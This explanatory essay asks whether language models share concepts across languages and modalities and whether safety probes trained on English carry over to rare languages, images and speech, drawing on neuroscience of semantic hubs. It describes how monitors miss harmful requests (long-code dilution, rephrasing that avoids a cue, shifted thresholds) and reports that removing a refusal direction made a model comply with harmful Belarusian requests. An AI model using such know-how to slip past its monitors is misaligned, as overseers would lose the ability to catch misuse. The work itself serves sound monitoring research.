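# Do language models form modality-independent concepts, and does it matter for oversight?

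## Models' internal representations and the monitors that read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Companies offer these models as assistants to people who write in dozens of languages, and many of the assistants also accept photographs and recorded speech. Some users ask for help with weapons or computer break-ins, so developers run automatic checks, called monitors, alongside the model. A monitor scores a request, a reply or the numbers inside the model, and alerts overseers when the score is high enough.

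A safety team that wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks might train a monitor on a few thousand labelled prompts, nearly all in English. A user might then send the same request in Amharic, photograph a handwritten copy, or read it aloud. The team needs to know whether the monitor still works in these cases, but it may have no Amharic examples to test it on.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that catch harmful prompts in English but often miss them in languages with little training text, in ciphers such as base64, and in images and audio. It attributes this to what Wei and colleagues had earlier called mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from a huge, varied body of data, but its safety training covers a much narrower set, so it may be able to answer a harmful question in Yoruba without having learned to refuse it.

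Researchers sort languages by resource level, which is roughly how much of the training text is in each language. English and Chinese are high-resource, while Amharic and Yoruba are low-resource even though each has tens of millions of speakers. There is no agreed cut-off between the groups. Developers rarely publish how much of their data is in each language, so people tend to use a language's share of the public web instead.

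If the model converts the English request, the Amharic one and the photograph into much the same internal state, a detector that reads that state needs training only once. How well it works across all three depends on what the internal state is and how the detector reads it.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers, often several dozen. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, a small network processes each token's list separately, and the layer adds both results to the list it received. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation (or "hidden state" in many papers) and usually has thousands of entries. The word "bank"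 starts with the same list in every sentence, but a few layers later the list differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, because attention has brought in information from the earlier words.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation h by a matrix O, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities: p = softmax(O·h). Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, roughly divide the layers into three groups. Early layers map the input into a space of representations, middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers turn the result back into words. People looking for representations of meaning therefore tend to look in the middle layers. Verma and colleagues, for instance, attached their text detector to layer 57 of 81 in Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

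Images and sound can't be split into text tokens, so developers handle them in one of two ways. More commonly, they start from a finished text model and attach an encoder, a separate network that turns patches of an image or slices of a recording into vectors. A small connecting network converts these to the same length as the model's token vectors, and the model's layers then process them alongside the text. Wu and colleagues examined two models of this type, LLaVA, which takes images, and SALMONN, which takes audio. Other developers train a single network on text, images and sound together from the start. With an attached encoder, later training has to fit pictures to concepts the text model already had, an order that joint training doesn't impose. Either way, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" both become activations of the same length in the same layers, so one detector can take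 either as input, though it may not give sensible scores for both.

### Directions, features and the tools for finding them

People can't interpret a model's activations by reading the several thousand raw numbers directly. Most tools for interpreting them rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space along which the concept varies. A related idea, superposition, is that a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

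A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without being told what to look for. It is a second, small network that rebuilds each activation x as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises large weights f, so nearly all the weights are zero for any one token. Each direction with its weight is a feature. People, or another language model, name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals,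 so up to about a third may be unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active over ten million tokens.

The logit lens takes less compute and needs no training. It treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and computes softmax(O·h). This shows which words the model's computation already favours at that layer. Wu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence that begins "This paper is so hard to". At each layer, the lens shows whether the English word "write" or its Chinese equivalent is more probable. But the method works best for single tokens, and in the early layers of Llama-3 it gave neither the English nor the Chinese candidate a better than chance probability.

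Both tools show what an observer can extract from an activation, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation partway through the model's computation, for instance by adding a multiple of some direction, then let the remaining layers run and compare the result with the unmodified output. Templeton and colleagues did this with their features and found that the model's behaviour shifted in line with the names they had given the features. A monitor can work even if it reads a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as that direction tracks harm beyond the examples the team collected.

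### Probes, scores and thresholds

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest version computes

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is the activation for input x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Training picks w and b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The weights w thus define a direction, much as a sparse autoencoder does, except that here human labels decide which one. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, as Verma and colleagues do.

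Each token in a prompt has its own activation, and how a probe combines them can greatly affect its accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 3,175 short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts. It missed 99% when the attack request sat inside a very long stretch of program code. The request still meant the same thing, but averaging over so many tokens diluted the signal from the few that mattered. A variant that used the highest-scoring tokens instead missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The design the paper selected averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

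Researchers summarise a probe's quality in two ways that people easily confuse. In this invented example, a team trains a probe on English and uses it to score six Amharic prompts, mapping the scores to between 0 and 1.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.55 |
| B | yes | 0.50 |
| C | no | 0.40 |
| D | yes | 0.35 |
| E | no | 0.20 |
| F | no | 0.10 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except C and D. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

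But a working monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. If the team set the threshold at 0.60 because that worked in English, the monitor flags nothing and misses all three harmful prompts. At 0.45 it catches A and B with no false alarms. At 0.30 it catches all three but wrongly flags C. The AUROC is 0.89 at every threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. Changing b in the formula moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order. If a new language shifts the scores in the same way, a probe can keep a high AUROC and still be useless at its old threshold.

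Thresholds have to be strict because harmful requests are rare. If 100 in a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 true alarms and almost 10,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by a formula that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Under an earlier weighting of fifty to one, the same probe design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated the classifiers compared in *Constitutional Classifiers++* so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. When a team sets one rate for traffic pooled across languages, the rates in individual languages can still be quite different.

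The choice of harmless examples also matters, because a probe can tell harmful prompts from everyday chat just by detecting the topic of hacking. Matched negatives, or hard negatives, are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording and topic, such as a request to explain how a well-known past breach happened. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of these, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts.

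### Reading activations and reading text

The older and still common kind of monitor reads text. It can be a guard model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, or a general language model instructed to do the same. Such a monitor works with any model whose text it can see, even if the monitor's owner has no access to that model's internals. It takes more compute than a monitor that reads internal representations, because a second model has to process everything. It is also limited to the languages and formats it can process. A small guard model with poor Amharic will have trouble with an Amharic request that the larger model it monitors handles easily. Speech has to be transcribed first, unless the guard accepts audio.

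An activation monitor, or probe, reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier. A probe also draws on the abilities of the model that will answer the request, which is its main advantage for rare languages. If the model can follow the request well enough to help, its activations should contain the relevant information. But the probe measures activations only along the direction w that it learned from its training examples, so it may miss that information. A probe is also tied to one model and needs access to that model's activations, so generally only the developer can build one for a closed model.

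Developers increasingly combine probes with text-reading classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text-reading classifier were more independent than those of two text-reading classifiers, so the pair caught more than either alone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes a newer method that falls between the two. The method adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and the model replies with a written safety assessment of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is measured against another classifier, so it doesn't reflect harm that both missed.

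### What laboratories use, and what they report testing

Activation monitors are now used outside research. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which runs a linear probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text-reading classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. In a month of trial scoring on real traffic, from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, announced new probes for cyber misuse that measure activations while Claude Opus 4.6 generates a response. At Google DeepMind, work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

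Public evidence suggests that OpenAI uses two tiers of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on the company's 2025 system cards, describe a fast filter that checks whether content concerns a topic such as biology. If it does, a more compute-intensive classifier is run. They discuss this system separately from methods that read a model's internals.

These documents contain very little about languages or modalities. Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for different languages, images or speech. Kramár and colleagues list nine test sets, which vary in prompt length, number of turns and kind of attack, but none tests another language, images or sound. Carlini and colleagues name no languages or modalities. The laboratories may well have run such tests without publishing the results, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the probes fail in a language such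 as Amharic, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Claude typically answers in the user's language, with quality that varies by language, and outputs only text. A monitor of its replies therefore has to handle many languages but only text, while a monitor of its inputs also has to handle images. Anthropic released a successor in November, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as improved in vision, among other things. The successor's general version has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

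Researchers have published tests of these monitors across languages and modalities for open models. Verma and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft, tested their activation classifier with Llama 3.3 on 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, with Molmo on images, and with LLaMA-Omni on speech.

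## What "modality-independent" can mean, and when it makes a monitor transfer

Researchers who call a concept "shared", "universal" or "language-independent" can mean at least four things. Even when several of them are true, a detector trained on English prompts can fail on Amharic prompts or photographs.

### Four ways to share a concept

The weakest claim is that the same unit responds to both inputs. A unit can be a neuron in a brain, a single entry in a model's activation, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The test is to present the word "dog" in English and in Swahili, or the word and a photograph, and check whether the unit is active each time. But a concept usually involves many units, and the others may differ. A unit can also respond to both inputs for a reason unrelated to their meaning, such as being active for any noun. Each autoencoder feature has its own direction, so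 if two inputs share a feature, their activations both have a component along that direction, whereas a single neuron contributes only one number out of thousands.

A stronger claim is that both inputs land in the same place in activation space. They may instead land in different places while the concept still varies along the same direction. Suppose that every Swahili sentence has the activation of its English counterpart plus a constant vector c that marks the language. The two activations then differ by c, but the step from a harmless sentence to a harmful one is the same in both languages because c cancels in the subtraction. Researchers usually estimate such a direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaling the result to length one. The cosine of the angle between the English and Swahili directions measures how well they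 agree, with 1 meaning that they coincide and 0 that they are at right angles.

Shared geometry means that the distances between concepts match. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "bridge" in English, it is equally close and equally far in Swahili. Some rotation R (mirror images count too) then lays one set of activations over the other:

h_Swahili ≈ R·h_English + c

But R may turn any particular direction far from its original orientation. Researchers test for shared geometry with orthogonal Procrustes analysis. They take pairs of translated sentences, find the rotation that brings the two sets of representations closest together, and measure the remaining gap.

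Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, measured both geometry and direction in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. They used 1,628 English sentences and machine translations of them into nine African languages, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. At layer 19, the Procrustes score, where 1 is a perfect match after rotation, was 0.77 for Swahili and 0.79 for Danish, so the two languages look about equally close to English. They also computed a direction contrasting sentences about African cities, foods, languages and landmarks with sentences about Western ones. The Danish direction was 26° from the English one, and the Swahili direction was 75° from it. The angle for harmfulness could be much smaller, because a model might well treat content about Africa differently in an African language. Nobody independently checked the translations. Still, the comparison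 shows that a good Procrustes score doesn't guarantee similar directions.

Even separately trained language models can share geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) computes, for each word, the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. This direction is v = Jᵀu, where u is the word's row in the output matrix and J measures how small changes at that layer affect the last layer, averaged over many texts. The paper then compares the angles between these directions across 23 language models from five families. Agreement reached 0.78 in late layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

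They then fitted a rotation on some words and used it to map other words from one model to another. They took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL, which accepts pictures. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant" for a photograph of a dog. The rotation was needed because the two models have different coordinates and activations of different lengths. A single model working in two languages has one set of coordinates, but it may or may not use the same directions for both. Brain recordings differ on this too. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) reports similar distances and directions across languages in the cortex, while *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports matching distances but distinct readout axes in the hippocampus.

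The remaining claim is that later computation uses the representation in the same way, whichever input produced it. Testing this requires intervening on the representation. For example, the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and removing it stops a model from refusing. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) removed the English refusal direction from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which raised the model's compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 99%. The model evidently uses this direction in the same way in both languages.

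The results for Bashkir and Tajik were less clear. The model already complied with 88% and 92% of harmful requests in these languages, and adding the English refusal direction cut that to 41% and 43%. But the directions that Ivanova computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts differed from the English one. Removing them when the model processed English prompts raised compliance to only 6% and 33%, compared with nearly 100% for the English direction. So the English direction can partly control behaviour in a language even when the direction estimated from that language is different. These results come from one model, and directions estimated from prompts it rarely refuses may be mostly noise.

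Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that models can share a harmfulness direction across languages without using it equally to refuse harmful prompts. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a harmfulness direction derived from the high-resource languages ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and well above chance in the rest. A monitor can tolerate the gap in refusals because it only reads the direction and doesn't depend on the model acting on it.

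### The format of concepts is a separate question

Philosophers and psychologists have long used much of the same vocabulary in a dispute about the format of concepts. They disagree about whether the brain stores the concept of a dog in a code it also uses for seeing, hearing and touching dogs, or in an amodal code, which belongs to no sense.

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) defends the sensory answer. While a person looks at a chair, attention selects part of the brain's perceptual state, and memory stores it as what Barsalou calls perceptual symbols. To think about chairs later, the brain partly re-creates that state. These symbols are modal because they belong to the brain's perceptual systems, and analogical because their structure corresponds, at least somewhat, to the perceptual state that produced them. To form amodal symbols, the brain would have to translate the perceptual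 state into a new code whose symbols bear no systematic resemblance to it, just as the word "chair" doesn't look like a chair.

Barsalou grants that amodal symbols combine freely into new thoughts and can represent propositions and abstract concepts, but objects that there is little direct evidence for them and that nobody has explained how the brain translates perceptions into them or how they come to refer to anything. Another difficulty is that damage to the visual system impairs knowledge of categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds. The philosopher Machery, in *The Amodal Brain*, argues instead that neuroscience supports amodal concepts. Machery explains the sensory activity that accompanies thinking as offloading, in which the conceptual system passes part of a task to perceptual systems when that helps.

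Experiments that seem to find amodal concepts often show only that the same pattern of brain activity occurs with several kinds of input. Leonardelli, Fait and Fairhall (2019), in *Temporal dynamics of access to amodal representations of category-level conceptual information*, recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains while they saw the names of famous people and places, and later pictures of them. A pattern that distinguished people from places when participants saw the names also did so when they saw the pictures. It appeared about 110 milliseconds after a picture and 195 milliseconds after a name.

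The paper calls such patterns amodal. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, had already objected to drawing this conclusion from earlier experiments. The word "dog" and a picture of a dog could both activate visual areas that represent how dogs move, in which case an area active for both would hold visual information. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that their earliest shared pattern seems to come partly from visual areas, which would fit Barsalou's explanation.

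Researchers add to the confusion by using "amodal" loosely. Barsalou reports that when the neuroscientist Alex Martin asked colleagues what they meant by the word, the overwhelming answer was "multimodal", meaning responsive to several senses. According to *What, if anything, can be considered an amodal sensory dimension?*, researchers also apply it to central processes such as the attentional bottleneck.

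Some recent work rejects the choice between modal and amodal concepts. Raia (2023), in *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate*, examines three proposed marks of a modal concept: its structure mirrors what it represents, it occupies a sensory area of the brain, or it responds to only one sense. Each is loose enough for both camps to explain the same data. For instance, if responding to several senses made a representation amodal, many representations that everyone considers perceptual would count as amodal. Raia recommends treating the difference between multimodal and amodal as a matter of degree. *Modal and amodal cognition* splits the contrast into two scales, from analogue to symbolic and from modality-specific to modality-general. Chiou and Lambon Ralph (2019), in *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components*, place their theory of a semantic hub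 between the two extremes and call the hub's concepts "pan-modality".

For a monitor, only the scale from specific to general matters, because a probe's score doesn't depend on whether the activation resembles anything in perception. A model could have an arbitrary, amodal symbol for "dog" in English and an unrelated one in Swahili, and a probe trained on the English one would miss the other. A code full of visual detail could represent a concept in words, pictures and sounds, and a probe would then transfer between them.

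Barsalou considers the internal codes of many artificial neural networks amodal, because networks that start training from different random weights end up with arbitrarily different internal states for the same input. The results of Murphy and Brostow complicate this. The coordinates do differ arbitrarily from model to model, but the arrangement of words isn't arbitrary, since it is similar enough for one rotation to map concepts between a language model and an image classifier that never saw text.

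### English as an internal pivot

Whether models "think in English" is also a separate question. The logit lens may favour English words in the middle layers even when the input is Chinese. Said and Shock distinguish two hypotheses about those layers. Wendler and colleagues investigated whether models process other languages through an English-oriented pivot representation, and Wu and colleagues proposed a shared semantic space that is not specific to any language.

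If English is a pivot, it is the natural choice for training a monitor, and the monitor should fail on languages that the model converts badly. If the space belongs to no language, training examples in any language the model handles well might work. But neither hypothesis guarantees transfer. The lens can favour an English word even when the activation is some distance from that of the equivalent English sentence. For an Amharic request, the lens could favour English words in the middle layers while the monitor's score still falls below a threshold set on English prompts.

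### The argument for transfer

The case for training a monitor on one kind of input and using it on another has four premises:

1. The model represents the concept in both inputs.
2. It does so along the same direction.
3. The monitor reads the concept and not a cue that accompanies it.
4. The threshold carries over.

Therefore the monitor works on both inputs.

For a linear probe this is a good argument, provided that noise doesn't obscure the difference between harmful and harmless scores. Evidence of shared concepts supports some of its premises much better than others. A unit that is active in both languages, or a close match in distances, is a reason to think that the model represents the concept in both, but neither shows that the direction is the same. To show that, researchers have to compare the directions or test the probe itself. No finding about the model alone can show that the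 monitor reads the concept, because this also depends on the monitor's training examples. A probe could learn to detect swear words even if the model's concept of harm were perfectly universal.

Shared use is useful indirect evidence, but it is not one of the premises. If removing the English direction changes refusals in Belarusian, the model must compute something along that direction in Belarusian too. For a probe that is a small neural network, like the one Verma and colleagues trained, more than a single direction has to carry over, because the probe's score can depend on combinations of many directions. For a monitor that reads text, the same premises apply to the guard model's activations.

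### Three failures in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how the argument fails. In this example, the first coordinate represents harm. In the source language, where the team trains its probe, harmless prompts have the activation (0, 0) and harmful ones have (2, 0). The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant, so the scores are 0 and 2, and a threshold of 1 separates them. The table applies the same probe and threshold to two invented target languages.

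| Language | Harmless | Harmful | Scores | AUROC | Harmful prompts flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 and 2 | 1 | yes |
| Shifted target | (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | no |
| Rotated target | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | no |

In the shifted language, the model represents harm along the same direction as before, and the probe still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. But it flags nothing, because 0.5 is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 fixes this completely. In all three models that Aziz and colleagues studied, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower average scores along the high-resource direction. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

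A team with no harmful examples in a language could instead set the monitor's threshold from ordinary traffic in that language, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat. This sets the false-alarm rate, but the team still wouldn't know what share of harmful requests the monitor catches.

The rotation preserves the geometry, so harmless and harmful prompts are still a distance of 2 apart in the rotated language, but both score 0 and no threshold on the probe can separate them. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly, and a team that knew the rotation could compute those weights from the old ones. The team might estimate the rotation from translated pairs of harmless sentences, as Murphy and Brostow fitted theirs on some words and applied it to others. But this only works for directions along which the sentences vary, so if every pair has a harm coordinate of zero,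 the pairs contain no information about where the harm direction went.

Real directions are rarely identical or exactly at right angles. If the harm direction in the target language makes an angle θ with the probe, harmful prompts score 2·cos θ, and at 60° they stop exceeding the threshold of 1. Ranking deteriorates too once the scores are noisy. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then

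AUROC = Φ(2·cos θ / 0.71)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.998 when the directions coincide, 0.994 at 26° and 0.77 at 75°. Those are the angles that Said and Shock found for Danish and Swahili on their Africa-versus-West contrast, so they illustrate the size of the effect and don't predict how a harm detector would do.

An angle of 75° is still far from what chance would produce. Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always within two or three degrees of perpendicular. So a paper can correctly report that directions in two languages are much more alike than chance would produce, even though a probe trained on one language loses much of its accuracy on the other.

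A probe that relies on a cue instead of the concept is harder to detect. The second coordinate now represents phrasing, with 0 for a statement and 2 for a command. The team's harmless training examples are all statements, at (0, 0), and its harmful ones are all commands, at (2, 2). Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all separate these examples perfectly, so the data don't favour harm over phrasing. Training that penalises large weights produces (1, 1), which uses both equally.

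Now take a target language in which the model recognises commands but not harm. Its harm coordinate is always zero.

| Language | Prompt | Activation | Score with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Source | harmless command | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Source | harmful command | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Target | harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Target | harmless command | (0, 2) | 2 |
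| Target | harmful command | (0, 2) | 2 |

In the target language, the probe can't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones, the matched negatives, because every command scores 2. The AUROC is therefore 0.5. The team would miss this failure if it compared harmful commands only with harmless statements, because the AUROC is then 1 in both languages and the concept of harm appears to have carried over. It would also miss the failure if it ran the matched test only in the source language, where harmless commands score 2 and harmful ones 4, so the AUROC is 1. The team therefore has to run the matched test in the target language. Adjusting the threshold doesn't fix the problem, because any threshold low enough to catch the harmful commands in that language also flags all the harmless ones.

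Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, report this kind of drop in Amharic. Harmful prompts were ranked above unrelated harmless ones almost perfectly, but above harmless look-alikes little better than chance. Aziz and colleagues did not use look-alikes as their harmless prompts, so some of the separation they measured in low-resource languages could likewise come from topic or phrasing.

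A matched test can fail for different reasons. In the example, the model had no representation of harm in the target language, but a harm direction that had rotated away from the probe could produce the same scores. To distinguish these cases, a team can train a new probe on matched examples in the target language. If the new probe works, the information was there along another direction. If it fails, the information is probably missing, at least at that layer and in a form that a linear probe can use. This test requires labelled harmful and harmless examples in the target language, which the team had hoped to do without.

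### Transfer without a shared concept

Successful transfer doesn't prove that the model has a shared concept either. A probe with weights (0, 1) responds only to phrasing, yet it separates harmful commands from harmless statements in both invented languages, including the one in which the model doesn't represent harm.

Real prompts contain many cues that survive translation. Chemical formulas, program code and web links look much the same in a Swahili sentence as in an English one. Even prompt length can be a cue. A classifier that only counted tokens reached an AUROC of 0.688 on the easier of the two English prompt sets that Balani and Panda used. Similarly, if the harmful images in a test are mostly screenshots of text and the harmless ones are holiday photographs, a detector that only recognizes screenshots will appear to detect harm.

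Such a detector may still be useful on ordinary traffic if the cue and the harm usually occur together, but someone trying to evade it can choose wording that avoids the cue. In the example, a harmful request phrased as a statement has the activation (2, 0) in the source language. The phrasing probe scores it 0, so the monitor misses it even in the language it was trained on.

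## Evidence from human brains: a semantic hub, concept cells and bilingual neurons

A person can recognise a dog from its bark, a photograph or the written word, and a bilingual person can do so from the word in either language. Neuroscientists have studied this ability by identifying the brain regions people need to understand both words and pictures, and by recording single neurons while patients encounter the same person or thing in different forms. The results come from different parts of the brain and support different senses in which a concept can be "shared" across these forms.

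### A hub for meaning

One long-standing theory holds that the brain has no central store of concepts. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, traces it to the work of Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert more than a century ago. On their account, the brain keeps the taste of an apple in the areas for taste, its shape and colour in the visual areas, and its name in the language areas. These areas are connected, so tasting an apple reactivates everything else the person knows about it, and the concept is just this joint activity. They therefore expected that only damage throughout the brain could destroy a person's concepts.

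Semantic dementia shows they were wrong about this. In this disease, tissue wastes away at the front of both temporal lobes, roughly behind the temples, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in the first important modern study. They had trouble with meaning in several modalities, but their perception, short-term memory and memory for everyday events held up. Alzheimer's disease, head injuries and some brain infections can also damage knowledge of meaning, but the damage is usually less pervasive, and patients' other problems with memory, attention or language make their test results harder to interpret.

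Lambon Ralph contrasts these patients with people who have lost only one way of accessing meaning. A person with word deafness has difficulty understanding spoken words, but can retrieve full information about the same concept from the written word or a picture. In semantic dementia, switching to a different kind of input doesn't restore the knowledge.

*Where do you know what you know?* (Patterson, Nestor and Rogers, 2007) proposed the hub-and-spoke theory to explain this pattern, and a 2017 review by Lambon Ralph and colleagues developed it further. The spokes are regions that each hold one kind of information, such as how things look or sound, how people handle them, or what they are called. The hub, in the left and right anterior temporal lobes, combines this information into a single representation of the concept. Its defenders think that links between features could not do this alone.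 An apple and a banana differ in shape and colour, yet people group both with fruit, so something has to represent similarity that the senses don't directly provide.

Researchers overlooked this region for a long time, partly because of their methods. Classical theories of language loss were based mostly on stroke patients, and the most common kinds of stroke rarely damage both anterior temporal lobes. Brain scanners also pick up a poor signal from the lower part of the region, and some studies did not scan it at all.

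Magnetic stimulation allows a more controlled test, because it briefly disrupts a small area in healthy people. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, review experiments in which stimulating the anterior temporal lobe impaired performance on tests of meaning but not on other tests. In one such experiment, Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010) stimulated the left or right temporal pole and then asked volunteers to judge which words, or which pictures, belonged together. Stimulating either side disrupted both kinds of judgement to the same degree but did not impair performance on a perceptual task of similar difficulty.

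Electrodes give more precise locations. Shimotake and colleagues (2015) studied six patients who had electrode grids over the underside of the temporal lobe because of epilepsy or a tumour. They recorded activity there while the patients did tests of meaning, then passed current through the same sites. They concluded that the front of the fusiform gyrus and the tissue beside it are crucial for understanding and expressing meaning in more than one modality.

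These findings are evidence that people need the same region to understand words and pictures, but they don't show that the region represents both in the same way. Disease, magnetic pulses and electric current all affect large numbers of neurons at once. Disrupting the anterior temporal lobe would therefore impair understanding of both words and pictures even if it contained separate but intermixed populations of neurons for their meanings.

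*Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* describes an earlier brain-scan experiment in which people heard the same words in two languages and judged whether each named something living. Classifiers could decode the words across the two languages from activity in several areas, including the left anterior temporal lobe. This result is some evidence for something closer to a shared direction, at least for two languages in one modality.

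### Objections to the hub

Supporters of grounded cognition, the view that Barsalou defends, can cite many scanning studies. For example, using knowledge of how things move activates an area for visual motion, and using knowledge of their sounds activates auditory areas. These results also fit the hub-and-spoke theory, which includes those areas as spokes. Strong versions of the grounded view include only the spokes, which is hard to reconcile with semantic dementia. Supporters of weaker versions could accept a region that links the senses and deny only that its code is amodal. Evidence from damage or stimulation can't settle whether they are right about the code.

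Another objection is that the two anterior temporal lobes do different jobs. The neurologist Guido Gainotti, for example, has argued that the left lobe supports verbal knowledge and the right lobe supports knowledge from the senses. In that case there would be two systems, and semantic dementia would impair both because it damages both sides. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that patients with damage mainly on the left typically lose verbal knowledge, while damage on the right mainly affects social or non-verbal concepts. Pobric and colleagues found no such division using magnetic stimulation, but the effect of stimulation is small and temporary, and their result may not hold for every kind of knowledge.

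Defenders of the hub have responded with a graded version, in which both lobes contribute to one system but each part is influenced more by the areas it is most connected to. The left side would then contribute more to processing words because it connects to the language areas. Newer scans that correct for distortion also fit a gradient from back to front. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, the rear of the region represents perceptual features and the front represents more abstract, multimodal concepts. The graded theory fits the evidence from patients better than a uniform hub does, but it is harder to refute because it can accommodate both equal and unequal effects on words and pictures.

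The angular gyrus, further back in the brain, may be another hub. The neurologist Norman Geschwind thought it was ideally placed to connect the senses with word meanings. It responds differently to real words and nonsense words, but Lambon Ralph notes that its activity often falls during such tasks, and that it takes part in so many others, from memory to attention, that its role in meaning is uncertain.

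A patient who fails tests with both words and pictures may still have the concepts. People with semantic aphasia, often after damage to the frontal or parietal lobe, seem to keep their knowledge but can't select the part a task requires. Moving a piano, for instance, requires different facts about pianos than playing one. These patients fail tests in every modality, so testing across modalities has to distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the patient can't use.

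### Cells that respond to a face and a name

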